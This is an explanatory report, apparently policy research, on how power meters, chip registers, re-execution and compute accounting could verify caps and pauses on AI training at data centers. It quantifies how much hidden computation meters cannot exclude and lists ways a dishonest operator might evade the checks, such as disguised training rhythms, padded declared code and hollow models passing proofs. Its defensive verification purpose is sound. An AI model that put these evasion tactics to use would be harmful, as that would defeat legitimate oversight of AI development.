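| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound (β) | Time for undeclared work to reach 10^24 operations | Can a verifier meet the condition today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work and its number format confirmed | 1.16 | 3.4 hours | Only with a separate method of confirming the work |
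| Declared work re-run, clock speed unknown | About 1 | 4 hours | Only with trusted machines for the re-run |
| Declared work re-run, clock speed and data storage known | 0.34 | 12 hours | No |
| Undeclared work at least as costly as the Pythia tests | 0.071 | 2.3 days | No, it is an assumption |
| No chip as cold as an unused one | 0.059 | 2.8 days | No, because it depends on the conditions above |

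Even in the best case, then, an undeclared run could reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in under three days. They estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 operations. At a bound of 0.059, undeclared work could reach that size in two weeks.

### From one chip to a whole site

These times are only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole facility. They measured A100s one at a time using the chips' own energy counters, while the example site has 71,000 chips of a newer type. Each chip has its own declared work and free time, but a meter for the whole site records only the chips' combined electricity use. The bound also depends on how the operator divides the work among the chips. Kimpson and colleagues list the calculation for many chips as an open problem.

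Random measurement errors would average out over so many chips, but most of the uncertainty in β comes from the operator's choices, such as the clock speed and the data. The same operator makes those choices for every chip, so there is no reason to expect their effects to cancel. Metering for longer doesn't help either, because undeclared work can grow in proportion to the length of the period. β stays the same while the number of operations it represents keeps rising.

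A meter at the grid connection would also measure cooling and electrical losses, adding uncertainty about how much power the computing equipment draws. Epoch AI estimates that these add 20–50% to the power of the computing equipment at AI data centers. With only that estimate and a reading of 100 MW, a verifier could tell only that the computing equipment was drawing between 67 and 83 MW. Measurements at the site would greatly narrow that range but not eliminate it.

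Newer chips could have a higher or lower bound than the A100, but nobody has published the measurements. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), a paper on measuring how efficiently chips are used, notes that Nvidia added 8-bit floating-point numbers in the generation that includes the H100 and 4-bit numbers in the next one. Faster formats raise the bound by increasing γ, the amount of work that could fit into free machine time. If undeclared work could run four times as fast as declared 16-bit work and nothing else changed, the A100's bound would rise from 1.16 to about 1.56. The format limits that Scher and colleagues allow for would prevent this increase but would also hamper permitted inference somewhat.

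The calculation uses only the total energy over a period and ignores how the power changed from moment to moment. Real chips cannot change their power arbitrarily, so Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier could learn more from a record of those changes. The record may also help identify the kind of work being done, which Kimpson and colleagues examine in their study of training detection. Adding heat or electromagnetic sensors could narrow the bound further, though Kimpson and colleagues have not yet calculated by how much.

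### Limits that suit a meter

The number of undeclared operations that a reading cannot exclude is

β × peak operations per second × length of the period

The amount of computation a meter could miss grows with the size of the site and with time, whereas a compute cap is a fixed number. Whether a meter is precise enough therefore depends heavily on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training above a stated size. Scher and colleagues set the lowest limit, at 10^24, while one other proposal sets it at 10^25 and two set it at 10^27. The table shows how long undeclared work at the example site would take to reach each of these sizes, as well as 10^26, which is roughly the size of recent training runs for leading models.

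| Size of run | β = 1.16 | β = 0.34 | β = 0.059 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3.4 hours | 12 hours | 2.8 days |
| 10^25 operations | 1.4 days | 4.8 days | 4 weeks |
| 10^26 operations | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 9 months |
| 10^27 operations | 5 months | 16 months | 7.7 years |

With a cap of 10^27, a bound of 0.34 would be useful at this site, because other methods would have more than a year to uncover a forbidden run. With a cap of 10^24, the verifier would need a bound of about 0.0055 to exclude a run of that size over a month. That is roughly a tenth of 0.059, the best bound that Kimpson and colleagues obtained with every condition met.

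The same bound allows more undeclared work at a larger site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the most powerful AI data center of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, would have the capacity of 1.4 million H100s. A bound of 0.059 there would correspond to about 83,000 H100s at peak speed, more than the whole example site. At that speed, undeclared work could reach 10^24 operations in three and a half hours and 10^27 in less than five months.

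A limit on computing speed is easier to check if it is close to the site's peak speed. One proposal's limit of 10^19 operations a second would be about 14% of peak speed at the example site, and a bound of 0.059 would leave an uncertainty of 41% of the limit. At a site with 11,000 H100s, the same limit would be 92% of peak speed and the uncertainty only about 6% of the limit. A site with 10,000 H100s could not exceed the limit in 16-bit operations, so counting the chips would be enough to show compliance, and the meter would mainly help to confirm that no extra chips were running.

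A meter reading can also provide strong evidence that a site did not carry out a large run, if the site used very little energy. Every operation takes at least r_min, whatever the operator has declared. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 10^24 operations need at least 142 megawatt-hours on top of the idle draw, so a site of A100s that used less than this above its idle draw over a year could not have carried out such a run. The verifier still needs to know the idle draw accurately, so this works best where most of the chips are disconnected. It can't rule out such a run at a busy site, because the example site uses 142 megawatt-hours in about 85 minutes at full load.

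For low caps at busy sites, a verifier would want to count operations more directly. H100s already contain counters that do this, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not for resisting a dishonest operator. The paper says secure on-chip counting still needs research and development, while power monitoring is deployable today but only for coarse detection. It cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

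## Can a meter show that a site running AI models is not training new ones?

If an agreement pauses training but allows inference, a verifier has to look at the timing of the chips' work, because total energy use is a poor guide to what kind of work they are doing. A fast enough meter can record some of that timing. In 2026, researchers tested this with the simulated power use of a whole site and the measured current of a single chip. They could usually tell training from inference, but nobody has yet tried either method on a working data center.

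### Why training has a rhythm

At the end of each step of a large training run, thousands of chips stop computing to exchange results, so that they all start the next step with the same updated model. The chips draw less power during the exchange, and none can move on until the slowest has finished, so their power draw rises and falls together.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this pattern to study its effect on power grids. In their model, a cycle takes about a second, the computing phase fills 55–80% of it, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. But large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings.

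Inference also makes a chip's power go up and down. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how a chip uses a lot of power to read a prompt and less to generate the answer, and waits between requests. But users send their requests at different times, so the servers don't normally go through these stages together.

The difference grows with the size of the site. If the power draw of N servers swings in step, the combined swing is N times that of one server. If the servers swing independently, the ups and downs partly cancel, and the combined swing is only about √N times that of one server. At the example site, which has 8,900 servers, the swing at the meter would therefore be about 94 (√8,900) times as large if the servers were in step as it would be if they were independent.

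### Following a rhythm that drifts

Looking for one frequency at which the power fluctuates unusually strongly is a poor test for training, because the timing of real training runs is irregular. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Over five minutes, the fluctuations may spread across so many frequencies that none stands out.

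Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a method that follows the rhythm as it moves, which they borrowed from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It takes five minutes of meter readings and works as follows:

1. Subtract the average power, which leaves only the fluctuations.
2. Cut the record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before.
3. For each frame, calculate how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz).
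4. Divide each result by the median for that frame and take the natural logarithm. This gives a contrast, L, which is high only where one frequency stands out from the others.
5. Choose one frequency per frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.

The score is

V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) ÷ number of frames

where one frequency step is 0.0625 Hz. Suppose a training rhythm is 20 times as strong as the median in every frame, so that L is about 3, and that it drifts by one step nine times. Its score is (36 × 3 − 9) ÷ 36, or 2.75. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps around at random, and a path that chased it would lose much of its score to the penalty for moving. There are 23^36 possible paths, but a standard technique called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

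The verifier raises an alarm when V exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set theirs at about 0.91, so that 1% of simulated compliant records would exceed it. One simulated inference record scored 0.73.

They tested the method on 200 simulated records of a site that mostly trained models and 200 of a site that mostly ran inference. The main job made up 90% of the varying load in each, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs (further training of existing models) shared the rest. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected every training record for drifts of up to 0.4 Hz and 96% at the largest drift, 1.5 Hz. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the records without drift but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

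A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a fully compliant site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this by combining the windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 compliant windows and calculate

p = (1 + number of compliant windows scoring at least as high) ÷ 5,001

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

They then multiply the values of e from successive windows and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. At a compliant site e averages about 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most about one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the test raised three false alarms. If each window of a training run outscored all 5,000 compliant windows, e would be about 35 each time, and the alarm would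 go off after two windows, or ten minutes.

The combined test still detected 87% of runs within a day when Kimpson and colleagues used the most effective disguise they tried. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

All these rates depend on how well the simulation resembles a real site. The training half has some support, since Ko and Zhu based their model on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half from the way serving software works and have not compared it with measured power. They deliberately made the inference noisy to make it hard to distinguish from training. But the false-alarm rate at a real site could be quite different, and a verifier would have to reset the threshold using records from a period when that site was known not to be training.

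### What the meter must record

The meter does not need to be especially fast. Kimpson and colleagues varied the number of readings per second and the period over which the meter averages each reading.

| Readings per second | Averaging period | Training records detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

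An agreement should therefore require at least two readings a second and an averaging period of no more than half a second. The averaging matters because it shrinks a fluctuation of frequency f by the factor

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

where τ is the averaging period in seconds. For a rhythm of 1 Hz, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second leaves nothing, because each reading then covers one complete rise and fall.

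Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast signals. At that rate, an unfiltered meter records a 1.2 Hz rhythm as 0.8 Hz, which the method can still find. Many instruments filter out signals too fast for their reading rate, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range up to 1.7 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues expect retrofitted meters to take ten readings a second, well above that rate.

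The range of frequencies searched may be a bigger problem than the meter. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, put the power swings from large training runs at 0.05 to 1 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose swings repeat every one to tens of seconds. The method of Kimpson and colleagues searches only down to 0.3 Hz, or one cycle every 3.3 seconds, so it could miss the main rhythm of some ordinary training runs. A verifier could search lower frequencies but would need longer frames, because a 16-second frame doesn't contain a full cycle of a 20-second rhythm. Longer frames make a drifting rhythm harder to follow.

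The rhythm may also be weak at the grid connection for lawful reasons. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), the American utility Southern Company limits swings in a site's power draw to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. An operator may have to smooth the load with batteries to comply, and the verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

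Several sites may share one training run, and readings from all of them could reveal the connection. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, calculate how much of the variation at several sites follows one common pattern. If all the sites vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the share for N sites is

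(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

The result is 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.87 for three sites with a correlation of 0.8. The method looks for shared episodes of 10 to 30 seconds instead of a rhythm of about one second, so it can use the one-second readings that utilities already collect. It was designed for grid planning and tested on a simulated grid, so its value against a dishonest operator is unknown.

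### Recognizing training on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe to the supply cable of an H200 and did not need a rhythm shared by many chips. The probe picks up signals far too fast for a site meter, and some of these come from a step that only training has. In inference, data passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. The update involves a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw drops briefly in a recognizable way.

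The researchers made 930 recordings of five seconds each. They ran 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, in inference and in three kinds of training, and recorded each combination ten times. The other recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier first separated AI work from other work and then training from inference. The researchers left out all recordings of some models, fitted the classifier to the rest, and tested it on the models they had left out, where it was right 97% of the time.

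That result is encouraging, but it would not be enough by itself for a whole site. If the classifier made the same share of errors at the example site, it would misjudge about 2,100 of the 71,000 chips in every five-second recording. Repeated recordings would help if the errors were random, but not if the classifier kept misjudging the same model. Gargiulo and Kulp also chose settings that ensured every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. For a run that updates its model less often, the verifier would need longer recordings.

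It isn't clear whether the classifier would work on another type of chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, offer some indirect evidence that it might. Their classifier used readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities that nine types of Nvidia chip reported once a second. It identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. When they fitted it to one type of data center chip and tested it on another, its accuracy stayed above 90%. But the readings pass through the operator's machines, and Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware would prevent the operator from changing them.

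### Comparing readings with an approved baseline

A verifier could also check whether the readings resemble those from work that inspectors have already approved, as Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expected a general classifier to do poorly in practice, because the operator might use different models, software or even chips from those the verifier had practiced on, and would have a motive to mislead the verifier.

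Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The inspectors confirm that the chips are running a permitted job, such as inference on a particular model on 128 H100s, and record the power draw and other measurements. Afterwards they compare new readings with this baseline without needing to see the code, though they may review it again if the readings depart from the baseline. The users' data could stay private, because a model should produce much the same readings whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Even temporary access to the code is sensitive, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a while with limited contact with their home country.

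*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is the first published test of this idea with a sensor outside the chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. He fitted a second model only to recordings of this work and used it to score how unusual each five-second window looked. He set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate set of permitted recordings would exceed it. To prevent a single odd window from triggering an alarm, the monitor required three out of five consecutive windows to be over the threshold.

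The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. On the test day he inserted 192 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, into permitted inference. He excluded four that the recording cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188 with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

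That false-alarm rate comes from a test in which the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but a test that short is still consistent with as many as six an hour. Even one alarm every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large site. If each of the example site's 71,000 chips had a monitor with that rate, inspectors would receive about 8,000 alarms an hour. They would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting, and nobody has tested how to do that.

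The baseline also has to be complete. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that mistake at once. They would find it harder to notice the mistake in another test, where he fitted the model only to answer generation but set the threshold using both answer generation and idle time. Idle time scored as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes but raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working.

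Inspectors can catch this kind of failure by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. In Kimpson's test, the good monitor flagged all the known training and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. He also recommends that inspectors witness the baseline recordings, since the monitor would treat any training during them as normal. The recordings should cover several days, because a monitor with a baseline from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

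A real site would need many more baselines than Kimpson's three, because every permitted workload has to be recorded. A company that rents its chips to customers might not know all of them. A training pause would make this somewhat easier, since the operator would have no new models to add, although software updates could still change the readings. It is also unclear whether baselines would work with a meter on a rack or a whole site. Kimpson's probe, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, misses the slow changes that such a meter records.

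An alarm from such a monitor means only that the chip is doing something inspectors have not approved. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the chip ran non-AI programs. Under an agreement that requires operators to declare all their work, an alarm would still be a reason to investigate, but not evidence of training.

### Compliant work that repeats

The rhythm test has a related weakness because it detects a regular schedule rather than training itself. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model, including inference on requests that arrive at regular intervals, a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle, and a power controller that switches back and forth. All three classifiers they tried labeled each load as training in at least 97% of records. Collecting more readings per second would not solve this, because no test of power records can distinguish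 two kinds of work that produce the same record.

Measurements support the concern about inference. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of chips serving language models, taking ten readings a second. When they kept a fixed number of requests running, the requests started together and finished at about the same time, and a new batch then replaced them. The power draw repeated in a cycle about as long as the average request. Kimpson and colleagues search for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so cycles from short requests could fall within their range. A company processing millions of documents might well keep a fixed number of requests running in this way.

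It is less clear that this would set off an alarm at a site's meter, because Wang and colleagues measured only a few chips at a time. Thousands of servers working through separate batches would drift out of step, and their combined swing would grow only as the square root of the number of servers. The same applies to the chips' own power controllers, which produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured. A false alarm is more likely where one program keeps a large group of chips in step, or where a meter covers only a few servers.

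Kimpson and colleagues suggest that verifiers keep a list of harmless rhythms in each facility's power use, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors. Inspectors would need access to the hardware to draw up the list. The list should be short, because verifiers can't use a listed frequency as evidence of training.

### Sites that are allowed some training

The rhythm test suits a total ban on training better than a ban on training above a certain size. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow post-training of up to 10^23 operations and supervised training of up to 10^24. The verifier would expect to find a rhythm at a site with such permission, and would need to know the size of the training run that produced it.

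The verifier cannot tell this from the rhythm. Its frequency depends on the model, the hardware and how the operator divides the work. The size of the swing depends on how many chips take part and how far each chip's power drops during the exchange. The verifier can measure how long the rhythm lasts, but must also know how many chips are involved. The table shows how much the number of chips matters at the example site, with chips running at 40% of peak speed.

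| Share of the site's chips in the run | Time to 10^23 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 hour | 9.8 hours |
| 10% | 9.8 hours | 4.1 days |
| 1.25% | 3.3 days | 33 days |

A rhythm that lasts ten hours could therefore come from a run at either limit. Kimpson and colleagues point out that estimating a run's size would also require the total energy used, and the hidden-compute bound shows that this total can rule out little.

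The last row of the table corresponds to the small training runs in the simulations. There were four, each taking up 1.25% of the varying load. The simulated compliant sites had them too, so the threshold allowed for them. At the example site, a run of that size would use about 890 H100s. It would exceed the draft's limit for post-training in a little over three days and the limit for new training in about a month. The reported detection rates apply to a run that dominates the site, not to smaller runs that could still break the rules.

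Meters closer to the chips would make training easier to detect. If all 890 chips were behind one of the 35 cables that feed the computing halls, they would make up over 40% of that cable's load. In one of the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, all three classifiers detected every run that accounted for half of the load on the meter. A site permitted to do some training therefore seems to need meters on its cables or racks, along with a declaration of which chips are training and when.

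*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike. In some current training methods, a model generates large numbers of answers and then learns from them. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that generating training data will one day take up most of the computation in training. A meter would probably register generating this data as inference, so a pause that permits all inference could allow an operator to do most of the computation for a new model without producing a training rhythm.

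## How would readings be checked against chip registers, declared work and inspections?

A power reading has many possible explanations, but a verifier can rule some of them out by finding out which chips the site has and what the operator used them for. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The verifier measures how much the operator used the chips, then checks that the declared work explains nearly all of that use. Combined with the chip register in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the procedure would have six steps:

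1. Inspectors count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register.
2. The verifier works out the most power those chips should draw and the most computation they can do.
3. Meters show how many chip-hours the operator used.
4. The operator declares what work the chips did.
5. Trusted machines re-run randomly chosen parts of that work.
6. The verifier subtracts the confirmed work from the measured use and investigates the remainder.

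Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, but only three call for re-running declared work. No published test has combined all six steps.

### Counting chips and setting a ceiling

Counting chips requires access but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Reading all 71,000 serial numbers at the example site would be slow, so inspectors could pick numbers from the register at random and ask to see those chips. If the register lists N chips, D of them are missing, and inspectors ask for n, the chance that they find at least one missing chip is about

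1 − (1 − n/N)^D

| Chips missing from the example site | Serial numbers to check for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 710 (1%) | 300 |
| 71 (0.1%) | 2,900 |
| 16 | 12,100 |

Inspectors can discover that the operator has moved 1% of the chips with a few hundred checks. They would have to check about one chip in six to notice the loss of 16 chips, the largest group that the draft would leave unmonitored.

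Sampling from the register cannot reveal unregistered chips. To find those, inspectors would choose racks at random and check every chip inside against the register. They would also have to test some chips, because an operator could put a valid serial number on a dummy, or on a faster chip than the register lists. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips' performance with that of known reference chips, or taking a few apart and scanning them. They are wary of using the manufacturer's figures, since the manufacturer could be helping the operator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues that includes destructive tests of sample hardware at its highest level, which they consider not yet feasible.

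Meters can help check the chip count. If an operator has replaced four of the 32 H100s in a rack with dummies, the rack will draw about 2.5 kW less than it should at full load. The operator could hide the shortfall with electric heaters, but an inspector who opened the rack would probably find them.

Once inspectors have confirmed the register, the verifier can calculate the most computing the site could do. The example site's chips can supply 51 million chip-hours in a 30-day month and perform about 1.8 × 10^26 16-bit operations at peak speed. A power reading above the site's maximum would mean that the register left out some equipment. But servers tend to draw less than their rated power. If the gap were as large as in the test that Vercellino and colleagues cite, a maximum based on rated power would let the operator add roughly one unlisted server for every five listed ones without exceeding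 it. Measuring the peak draw of some servers that inspectors have examined would be safer.

A register that listed more than AI chips would also help inspectors check meter readings. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests confidential hardware inventory reports that list AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the feasibility of these reports as low for now because no central body has the power to demand them.

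### Confirming the declared work

Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter cannot show that the declared work took place. An operator could declare a month of fictitious inference while running forbidden training. Re-execution makes this harder. The operator keeps records of its work, and the verifier re-runs random parts of it on trusted machines and checks whether the results match. For training, the verifier starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and repeats the steps up to the next checkpoint. For inference, it re-runs a sample of requests.

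The number of re-runs needed depends on the smallest amount of fictitious work the verifier wants to catch. At the example site's speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. If the operator declares fictitious work to hide this run, that work makes up 1.6% of its 44 million declared chip-hours. If the verifier samples in proportion to chip-hours, and every re-run of fictitious work exposes it, about 190 samples give a 95% chance of catching the operator. At 1,000 chip-hours per sample, this would occupy about 260 trusted H100s for the month. Catching a run of 10^23 operations, the draft's limit for post-training, would take ten times as many chips.

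Re-running honestly declared work doesn't always give identical results. Chips may add a long list of numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Baker and colleagues think operators could make inference exactly repeatable with little overhead by recording the random choices, keeping requests in the same batches and using whole-number arithmetic. For training, the verifier might have to accept small differences. In the limited experiments so far, these were small compared with the signs of cheating.

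Even an exact match doesn't prove that the operator did as much computation as it declared. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to inflate the figure:

- submitting the same job more than once
- adding calculations to the declared code that the chips never carried out
- declaring inference whose answers the operator could predict without running the whole model

The verifier can look for duplicates and ask for intermediate results as well as final answers. Baker and colleagues expect the padded code to be the hardest of these to detect. An operator might also submit "training" code that only loads finished parameters disguised as data. Defenses exist against the known tricks, but no theory guarantees they would work against new ones.

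Cryptography does not yet offer an easy replacement for re-execution. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gong and colleagues showing that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs of inference with little computation.

Re-execution also requires operators to keep records that may contain medical data or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the records after a few days if nothing looks wrong, or letting large customers store their own. Storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference.

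### Three ways to do the accounting

Baker and colleagues describe three versions of compute accounting, which differ in what the verifier measures and how much of that measurement the operator can explain by declaring work.

| Version | What the verifier measures | What declared work explains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Hours in which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization) | Utilization varies between jobs |
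| Operations | Operations, estimated from power | Declared operations × allowed ratio of executed to necessary operations | Energy per operation varies |
| Physical signatures | Hours in which chips were active | Hours in which power and other signals match the declared work | An operator might imitate a signature |

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into necessary operations. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

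The chip-hours version needs the simplest equipment, since a meter on each server can show when its chips are active. But the result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Suppose the operator of the example site declares 6.3 × 10^25 operations for the month. That work takes 44 million chip-hours at 40% utilization but only 39 million at 45%. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator reaches 45%, the operator could use about 5 million chip-hours for undeclared work without creating a mismatch, enough for almost eight runs of 10^24 operations.

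The operations version doesn't depend on how long the work took, because a chip performs no operations while it waits. The verifier instead has to convert energy into operations, with the large uncertainty that Kimpson and colleagues measured. It also has to decide how many repeated calculations to allow in training. Repeats can make the chips more productive overall, so a verifier can't assume the highest possible utilization in one version and allow no repeats in the other.

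A less obvious problem is that a reading can fit more than one kind of work. Suppose one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator says that the first server did 100 units of A and the second did 100 of B. In fact the first did 200 of B and the second did 200 of A, so half of the work is hidden. Baker and colleagues would counter this by accepting only explanations that make efficient use of the servers.

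In the signature version, the verifier runs the declared work on similar machines, records their power use over time, and accepts only the hours at the site when power use matches that record. Kimpson's monitor, which compares a chip's current with recordings of approved work, shows that something like this can work on one chip. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator could compress a job into fewer hours while preserving its signature, and want researchers to test whether this is possible.

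For a first agreement, checking chip-hours, with power signatures as a second check, seems most practical. The chip-hours check would miss a trick that raised utilization from 40% to 45%, but the trick might well change the pattern of power use, so the signature check could expose it.

### Allowances for honest operators

An honest operator can also fail the test. If the verifier assumes 45% utilization and the operator achieves only 40%, about 5 million chip-hours of lawful work will look unexplained. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming the utilization that good operators reach in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum. About 50% is already common for training. The verifier could also help a less efficient operator improve, perhaps with financial compensation. Governments may dislike this because it transfers technology to a rival, but Baker and colleagues think the possible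 gains are too limited for that to matter much.

A company may deliberately run its chips below their most productive setting to give users faster answers, and the verifier would need to confirm this from measurements or from customers. Weather also affects how fast chips work. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A run of 10^24 operations would take about the same share of a month's computing at the example site, so this variation could hide such a run or trigger a false alarm.

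The verifier could time the re-runs to set a separate allowance for each type of job, since a single generous allowance would let a dishonest operator hide too much undeclared work. If a job takes 100 hours on the operator's chips and 97 on identical trusted ones, a 3% allowance may be reasonable. If it takes only 80 hours on the trusted chips, the operator should explain the difference.

Operators would need to declare waiting time separately, because chips that wait with a program loaded draw extra power and a simple meter rule might count them as active. The verifier could then check that power stayed well below its working level during those hours.

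### A month at the example site

The table shows how the accounts might look for a 30-day month, using the chip-hours version.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share of the hours available | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available (71,000 chips × 720 hours) | 51 million | 100% | Register and chip count |
| Chips off or idle | 5 million | 10% | Meters |
| Chips in use | 46 million | 90% | Meters |
| Explained by declared work | 44 million | 86% | Declarations and re-runs |
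| Unexplained | 2 million | 4% | Subtraction |

Two million chip-hours is equivalent to about 2,800 H100s running all month. At 40% of peak speed, the possible computation is

2 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations a second × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

The operator explained about 96% of the chip-hours used, but the rest could include nearly three training runs at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. To rule out even one such run, the unexplained use would have to be below 700,000 chip-hours, or 1.5% of the hours in use. To rule out a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP, it would have to be below 70,000 chip-hours. An unexplained 4% would be much less worrying at the larger scale that Baker and colleagues had in mind.

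The verifier would start by checking where and when the unexplained hours occurred. Server meters might show that 87 racks ran all month with no declared job. This would be much more suspicious than 28 unexplained hours on every chip, which could come from failed jobs, restarts and a slightly wrong utilization figure. But the hours would also be evenly spread if the whole site trained a forbidden model for an hour a day, adding about 10^23 operations to the run each day, so the verifier would have to consider timing as well as location.

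The verifier also needs to carry the remainder forward each month, because an operator can pause a training run and resume it later. If an agreement let the verifier ignore remainders below 500,000 chip-hours a month, an operator could pass every monthly check and still exceed 10^24 operations by the second month.

### What each check adds

The entries in the accounts come from different sources, so an operator who falsifies one usually has to falsify others to match.

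| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and serial numbers | Chips that have left the site or are not on the register | What the chips are doing |
| Power meters | Chips running when the operator says they are idle | Whether the declared work is real |
| Re-execution | Fictitious or altered work | Work that the operator did not declare |
| Compute accounting | Undeclared work larger than the margin of error | Small runs |
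| Inspection of cables and rooms | Power supplies that bypass the meters | Changes between visits |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Schemes that many employees know about | A small, loyal team |

An operator who secretly trained a model on 3,000 declared chips would pass the chip count, but the meters would show that the chips were busy. The operator would have to declare some other job to explain the hours, and its results would have to hold up when the job is re-run, even though the chips never had time to do it. The operator might copy results from work done elsewhere, but would then have to hide the chips that did that work. Baker and colleagues note that the checks support each other here. The cap on total computing also limits how much of it an operator can use to produce convincing fakes.

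The scheme would also need people's help. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many data center staff. But fewer people could be needed as AI takes over more of the work.

### How nuclear inspectors account for missing material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a similar kind of accounting. As Krawec describes it, a facility submits a physical inventory listing, which gives the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material. The IAEA compares these declarations with its inspectors' data in a material balance evaluation. The basic sum is

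missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The same sum works for a chip register. It is more exact there because inspectors can count every chip, whereas measurements of powders and liquids always have some error. If a site starts the month with 71,000 chips, receives 500 and ships 200, it should end with 71,300, and even one missing chip needs an explanation.

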